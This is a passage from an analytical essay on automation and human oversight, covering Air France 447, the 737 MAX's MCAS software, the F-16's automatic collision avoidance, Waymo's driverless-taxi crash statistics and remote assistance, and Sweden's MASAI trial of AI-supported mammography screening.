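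A different crew might have made the same mistakes. BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not used the procedure and had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Those flights stayed close enough to their intended paths to end safely. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators knew that probes could ice up, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed, and had not asked whether crews were using it.

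### The Boeing 737 MAX: software acts on one bad sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down in those conditions by tilting the horizontal tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

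On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. A sensor on the left side of the aircraft overstated the angle between the wings and the oncoming air by about 21 degrees. The MCAS software relied on that sensor alone, although the aircraft had another on the right. It therefore pushed the nose down when the aircraft was not close to stalling.

The captain used a switch on his control column to tilt the tail back. This worked, but it also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. He corrected it more than 20 times in just over five minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer was searching through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the faulty sensor had also caused false speed and stall warnings. The captain then asked him to take over but did not tell him about the constant corrections. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the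 pull needed to hold the nose up rose to 103 pounds. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft hit the sea.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told them that the aircraft was diving. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain then switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and they adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. But his written report left out the tail movements and how he had stopped them, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of them.

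Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds, which in effect assumed that they would diagnose it that quickly. On both flights, the pilots did start pulling on the control column within two or three seconds of the first activation. Finding out why the nose kept dropping took much longer, and the Lion Air 610 crew never found out.

That assumption also reduced testing. Boeing's simulator trials covered an unwanted tail movement of 0.6 degrees, but the final version of MCAS could move the tail 2.5 degrees at low speed. The larger movement takes about nine seconds at the normal rate of 0.27 degrees a second. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to correct each one fully. Boeing in effect assumed that pilots would have a catch rate close to 100%, and therefore rated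 the hazard below the level that would have required a detailed analysis of how one failed part could cause it.

Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They blamed the software, but also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's teamwork.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to Key.Aero. A faulty angle reading had again made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, Flightradar24 reports. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, thinks a bird probably knocked off part of the sensor. It also points out that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash.

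The investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the existing procedures would have let the pilots recover the aircraft. BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. Even if the NTSB is right, only one of these three crews recovered the aircraft, and they had a third pilot to help. A procedure that works in theory is weak protection if pilots must first identify it amid several alarms.

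Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing kept MCAS in its redesign but limited its power over the pilot. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column.

### The F-16: a machine takes over from a pilot who has passed out

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, because the force drains blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented or focus so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which flies the aircraft out of danger. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

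The system combines the aircraft's position, speed and direction with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started at that moment, which would roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. It performs the recovery only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

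The height needed for the pull-up depends on the speed and the angle of the dive. If v is the speed, θ the dive angle, n the pull in multiples of gravity and g the acceleration due to gravity, the height lost is roughly:

v²(1 − cos θ) / (g(n − 1))

A fighter in a 30-degree dive at 900 km/h needs about 210 metres to level out with a 5 g pull. In a 60-degree dive, it needs about 800 metres, plus whatever it loses while rolling upright. Flying level over flat ground, it needs almost none. The system therefore doesn't need to intervene during a fast, low pass, but has to act much higher up in a steep dive. An alarm set to a fixed height would interrupt the low pass needlessly and might come too late in the dive.

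Pilots would have switched off a system that kept interfering, so the designers required it first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. They set the trigger so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. The delay gives the pilot time to act and makes a failure to act good evidence that something is wrong. Pilots can still override the recovery.

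In 2016, a trainee flying over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived while his instructor called on him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled the aircraft up, and he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16 pilots. Reviewers judge from flight recordings whether a pilot would have died without the system, and there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

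### Who should have the last word

Air France 447 and the 737 MAX crashes both began with false sensor readings. Airbus had designed its computers to stop using such readings and give the pilots full control, while Boeing's MCAS software kept acting on them, moving the tail to push the nose down.

Either crew might have survived if its aircraft had taken the other's approach. If MCAS had shut itself off when the two sensors disagreed, the Lion Air pilots would still have had to deal with false warnings, but they could have flown the aircraft. If the Airbus computers had held a safe nose angle and thrust until the speed readings returned, which took about a minute at most, the Air France pilots might never have had to fly by hand. Such a function would be harder to build than it sounds, because it would have to work in turbulence and with other kinds of failure.

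Giving the pilot final authority is therefore safer in some failures and more dangerous in others. There is a good case for letting the F-16 system take control, because it acts briefly and when the pilot has probably stopped flying the aircraft. The case for MCAS was much weaker, because it could act repeatedly on one sensor's reading, against pilots who were awake and pulling the other way. The F-16 system would also be dangerous if its map or position data were wrong.

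### What happens to pilots' manual skills

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose the skills they need in an emergency readily applies to long-haul pilots, who rarely take off or land and leave the cruise to the autopilot. In the six months before the crash, the Air France co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, one for every 23 hours of flight. An internal Air France safety review, which BEA cites, had found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

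The best direct evidence on manual flying skill comes from simulators. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand, without the usual guidance on the display. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues found a similar link in 2010 among 66 airline pilots, particularly for speed control.

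These studies compared pilots with different amounts of practice rather than following the same pilots over time, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. For example, long-haul pilots also fly heavier aircraft and cross time zones.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their hand control and instrument scanning skills, even when they reported little practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Sixteen pilots are too few for precise estimates, but the result fits the Air France and Lion Air accidents, in which the crews could move the controls but could not work out what was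 happening.

Hand-flying more approaches would help pilots fly precisely, but would probably help less with diagnosing failures. The BEA noted that simulator sessions follow a known script, so pilots expect the failure and have the response ready. Airlines could include some failures without warning, although no simulator can reproduce every combination of alarms.

### One pilot at the controls during cruise

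Long flights often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain on duty. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, a flight would carry two pilots, who would take turns alone at the controls during the cruise. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airbus worked on the idea for its A350 with the airline Cathay Pacific.

A flight that now needs three pilots would need only two after the change. Airlines would save on salaries, hotels and training, and would find it easier to staff their flights. Airbus expects the industry to need 633,000 new pilots between 2025 and 2044. In an often-cited 2017 estimate, the investment bank UBS calculated that removing pilots altogether could save airlines about $35 billion a year, but resting one pilot during cruise would save far less.

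The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether having one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as having two on duty. In 2025, the researchers concluded that they could not sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpit designs. A lone pilot might fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, would have nobody to catch mistakes, and would leave the controls unattended when using the toilet. The resting pilot might need several minutes after waking to think clearly.

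Air France 447 shows how little time a resting pilot might have to return and help. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already in a deep stall. The two co-pilots at the controls had not prevented the stall, but BEA judged that the second co-pilot's early calls to descend would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them properly. A pilot flying alone would have had nobody to make those calls.

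Supporters can reply that the proposal assumes better automation than the A330 had, including systems that detect an incapacitated pilot and handle more failures. Such automation would meet some of the objections, but it would also leave the lone pilot with less practice and harder failures to diagnose. EASA has set aside its plans for rules on single-pilot cruise and turned to "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots on duty. Manufacturers can therefore test the new automation while a second pilot is there to check it, although airlines will not save on crew costs in the meantime.

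## Driverless taxis

Some cars drive themselves while a person at the wheel watches, and others have nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers put both on one scale of automation levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, explains this scale in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, needs a driver who stays alert and can take over at any moment. Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over when prompted, are very rare. A Level 4 system needs no supervision but works only in certain places and conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere.

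### Cars that a driver supervises

A Level 2 driver has the same monitoring job as an airline pilot in cruise, but much less time to react. At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 metres every second. IIHS warns of the fading attention that Bainbridge described and says many drivers trust the technology too much.

With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine steps in briefly when a crash is close, much as the F-16's system does. According to Waymo, this braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about one crash in eight. A Level 2 system may not bring the same benefit, because the driver's job is to supervise the machine.

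To measure the effect of Level 2 systems, researchers would need to know how many crashes happened and how many miles people drove with the system on. They would also need to compare driving with and without the system on similar roads, because drivers may use it mainly where driving is easy. American regulators collect crash reports for these cars, but the reports lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The safety case for supervised driving is therefore weaker than that for emergency braking.

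Companies also use human supervision when they test cars that will eventually drive alone. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was supposed to be supervising the car and catching its mistakes. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, investigators examined how Uber oversaw that driver, as well as the company's test procedures, its safety culture, and state and federal policy on testing.

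Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary. They judged 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police, and 25 of those happened when the car was not operating driverlessly. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so the data cannot show whether a supervisor made a crash more or less likely.

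### How Waymo compares itself with people

The main argument for driverless taxis is that they harm fewer people than human drivers. Testing this claim requires a crash rate, because crash counts rise as the fleet grows. Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its driverless cars covered about 5 million miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the next 18 months, so crashes per mile fell by at least half. Part of that fall came from a rule change in June 2025 that exempted some minor incidents from reporting.

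Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

The benchmark counts vehicles that crash, because counting collisions would be unfair to Waymo. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one collision in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but counting collisions for the human drivers would make Waymo's rate look twice as high as theirs.

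People also fail to report many crashes to the police. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for them by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was parked in a proper space, because police data do not count such vehicles either. For serious injuries, it requests the police report and checks how badly the officer thought people were hurt.

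Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found that Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments than human drivers. The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types studied. The largest reduction was in injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

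The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer crashes than expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 (95%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 (82%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 (82%) |

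Intersections still account for much of the difference. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles there, where the benchmark would predict 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A car that brakes in time can still be hit from behind, and in the IIHS data other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 13 times, while Waymos rear-ended other vehicles twice.

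### Three serious crashes instead of 58

If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three. With so few crashes, chance could easily have made Waymo's count one or six.

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If Waymo's cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. If they averaged only 0.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The 95% interval around three therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both by 58 gives about 1% and 15%, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

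That interval treats the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers as exact, but the figure is an estimate. More than half of it comes from San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles, compared with 0.15 in Los Angeles. Still, the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If human drivers would have had only 29 serious crashes, three would still be a reduction of 90%, and the pessimistic end of the interval would be a reduction of 70%.

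The count of three serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report before publishing. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The human figures in the IIHS study can be used for a rough comparison. In 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

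By August 2026, three fatal crashes had involved a Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that none was considered the Waymo's fault. In two, another vehicle hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas in August, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against the side of a Waymo. By the June cut-off, which excludes the Dallas crash, there had been two fatal crashes, compared with about six expected.

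The 95% interval for a count of two fatal crashes is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 96% lower than the human rate to 20% higher. Serious crashes are about ten times as common, so they allow a much clearer comparison over the same distance.

If Waymo continued to have a third as many fatal crashes as expected, the difference would become statistically significant at about 410 million miles. Waymo would reach that distance in early 2027 at the 4 million miles a week it reported in spring 2026. But the estimate of six expected fatal crashes may be too high, because almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes on faster roads are more likely to be fatal.

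### The insurers' review

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check so far, although it is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with several of Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. They and Riexinger dealt differently with crashes that people do not report. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of raising the human figure. They decided that a reasonable person would or might have called in only 22% of the crashes.

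That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the reduction to 67%, even though Waymo had driven mostly in Phoenix, where people crash more often than average.

Whether a crash warrants calling the police is a subjective judgement. Teoh and colleagues compared theirs with signs in the reports that police had been involved. These signs appeared in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor for a police call, 42% of the uncertain cases and 68% of the clear ones. The coding is imperfect, but it did separate minor crashes from worse ones.

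Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven only half a million miles and crashed twice. The study found no clear difference for cyclists, because Waymo had only three crashes involving them. The company's own later figures, which cover over five times the mileage, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

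### Objections to the comparison

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation. Waymo replies that other researchers can reproduce its results from federal crash reports and files on its website. In the IIHS study, outside researchers reached a similar result, but they still relied on mileage data from Waymo and crash descriptions from the companies.

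Companies do not always report crashes honestly or fully. In 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Federal regulators later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash. A serious crash is hard to hide when police and journalists also hear of it, so underreporting is a bigger worry for minor injuries than for the three serious crashes. Neither Cruise nor Waymo's current competitors have published enough mileage to calculate their crash rates, so the results cannot be extended to driverless cars in general.

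Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that the benchmark comes from the same cities and also leaves out freeways. That makes the comparison fair for those cities, but none of them gets much snow, so it is little evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. This may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

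The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to the size of the benefit. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles can be set against three human rates:

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 82% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| IIHS, police-reported crashes across whole urban areas | 1.49 | 55% |

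The last row probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it compares every injury claimed after a Waymo crash with only the human crashes reported to police. The two sets of figures also cover different years. But the human rate in the last row is less than half the rate in the first, and the gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 and IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its taxis are busiest, while the IIHS figure also covers Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo does better than human drivers in every row, so the dispute is over how much safer its cars are.

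Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of their cars are old. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* suggests comparing Waymo with newer cars that have driver-assistance features. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explained little of the difference.

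A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues say that beating the average driver does not by itself make a driverless car safe. But the average driver is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, because the taxis would mostly replace trips by ordinary drivers.

Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, so a crash can injure fewer people. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell as much as injury crashes.

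Extra traffic could still reduce the benefit. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but the effect depends on which trips its taxis replace. With an injury-crash rate 18% of the human rate, Waymo prevents such crashes overall only if every 100 miles its taxis drive, with or without passengers, replace more than 18 miles of human driving. That is likely if most riders would otherwise have taken a car, but unlikely if most would have walked or taken the train.

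### A child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and run into the road in front of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, puts the Waymo's speed at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. The Waymo braked before hitting her. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

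In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an outside commentator argues that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt the child far more. A car at 25 mph has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph.

But a careful driver might have been going even slower than the Waymo. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond a zone with a 15 mph limit, during the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, according to The Washington Times (2026). With hard braking, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 1.5 metres from 10 mph. Driving as a cautious parent would outside a school is a higher standard than driving more safely than the average driver, and federal investigators have not yet said whether the Waymo met it.

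### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

Crash rates don't capture dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its signals while children get on or off. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymos passing such buses between the start of the school year and November 2025. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

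Even if none of these 25 violations led to a collision, the collision risk could still be as high as about 11% per violation, because at that risk there would be a 5% chance of no collisions in 25 violations. The true risk is probably much lower, but 25 violations are too few to prove it.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to change their software. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

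Much the same happened with roadworks. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November and called them an imminent hazard to public safety, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* adds that the company stopped offering freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

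Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so they cannot settle the dispute about freeways. The repeated failures also weaken a common argument for driverless cars, that a company can fix a mistake in every car with one update. If the update doesn't fix the mistake, the whole fleet still has it.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the same bus. A researcher comparing Waymo with human drivers would need to know how often each meets a stopped school bus and how often each drives past.

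### What remote staff still decide

A Waymo car drives itself, but when its software has low confidence about a scene, it can request information or advice from a remote assistance agent. The software determines when to send a request. The agent does not watch the whole journey, so there is no human on the loop in the usual sense.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account of the Austin incident, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to an agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car behind followed.

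The car acted correctly until the agent gave it false information. Better recognition software might have made the query unnecessary, but once the car had sent it, the outcome depended on the agent. Waymo could make the car stay stopped when its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the agent says, or require a second opinion before it passes anything that might be a school bus. Either rule would sometimes leave a taxi blocking the road unnecessarily. That can be disruptive too, as it was in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymos blocked streets during a power cut.

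Remote staff cannot protect against sudden danger. In Santa Monica, the agent acted only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. Agents also cannot help with a hazard that the car fails to recognise, because the car will not request help. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, remote assistance is likely to catch the error only if something else makes the car hesitate.

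Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The crash statistics reflect the combined performance of the cars and the remote agents. Separating the two would require records of how often the cars request help and how often the agents give wrong answers. Federal crash data do not distinguish between people who advise a car remotely and people who steer it remotely, and Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require that distinction.

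## Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend double reading because a second reader finds some cancers that the first misses. But radiologists find cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women screened, so nearly all second readings confirm a normal result. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

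Researchers in southern Sweden tested a system in which a radiologist read every mammogram and software determined whether a second radiologist also read it. This is more cautious than Waymo's approach, in which a taxi requests human help only when its software has low confidence.

### One reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

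*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists could see the program's risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists had to look at the unmarked image first. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists looked at it again.

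The trial counted workload in readings, including those at consensus meetings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give enough detail to rebuild the count:

| Readings | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reading of every mammogram | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second reading of every mammogram | – | 52,872 |
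| Second reading, score of 10 | 3,800 | – |
| Second reading, software gave no score | 368 | – |
| Consensus meetings, two readings each | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Total that the trial reported | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reported totals give a 44% reduction in readings. Nearly all of the reduction comes from second readings, which fell from 52,872 to about 4,200. Because one radiologist still reads every mammogram, this design can never save much more than half of the work.

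Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists but assumed 50 readings an hour, so the 48,444 readings saved would have taken about 970 hours. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the AI mostly removed second readings of ordinary-looking mammograms, which are probably the quickest. The software also costs money, and the researchers have not yet published their analysis of whether it is worth the price.

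### Results after two years

A screening programme can find more cancers simply by recalling more women, so the trial needed several measures. The most important was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final figures in the *Lancet* in January 2026:

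| Measure | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate: cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the earlier paper by Hernström and colleagues, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

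Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening finds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening therefore found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. Sensitivity improved across age groups and breast densities, but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. For those, it was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

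### The 12% reduction in interval cancers

News reports emphasised the fall from 93 interval cancers to 82. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, for example, reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%, which the trial does not establish.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as saving labour. The researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, which at the control group's rate would be about one extra for every 2,800 women screened. Whether the saved work is worth that risk is a value judgement, and another country might choose a stricter margin.

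To pass, the trial had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates was below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. The standard formula for such a confidence interval reproduces the published figures. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the formula would have given an upper end of about 1.21, which is over the limit.

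The same confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, rightly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

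The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59. This reduction is larger, at 27%, but the same formula gives a range from about 51% fewer to 8% more.

A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction in interval cancers. Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some of these cancers. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only 20 to 30% of cases. By that estimate, a radiologist who caught every such sign would have prevented between 19 and 28 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

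### Why fewer readings found more cancers

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. In MASAI, the software mainly directed the radiologists' attention. Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers found in the AI group were distributed among the risk scores, using the first 80,000 women in the trial:

| Risk score | Share of mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
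| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.2% | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | 15.9% | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 76.2% | 6 | About 5,000 |

A second reading of a mammogram with a low score therefore has very little chance of finding a cancer, so dropping these readings could let the AI group find as many cancers as the control group with about half the work. The AI group found more, and the additional cancers must have been found because of the scores and marks, which the control group's radiologists did not have.

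The researchers showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions. A radiologist who knows that one in 14 of these women has cancer is likely to look harder and to recall a woman on weaker evidence. Unlike a general instruction to be more suspicious, the AI score probably raised radiologists' suspicion only for a small group in which it was often justified, and lowered it for everyone else.

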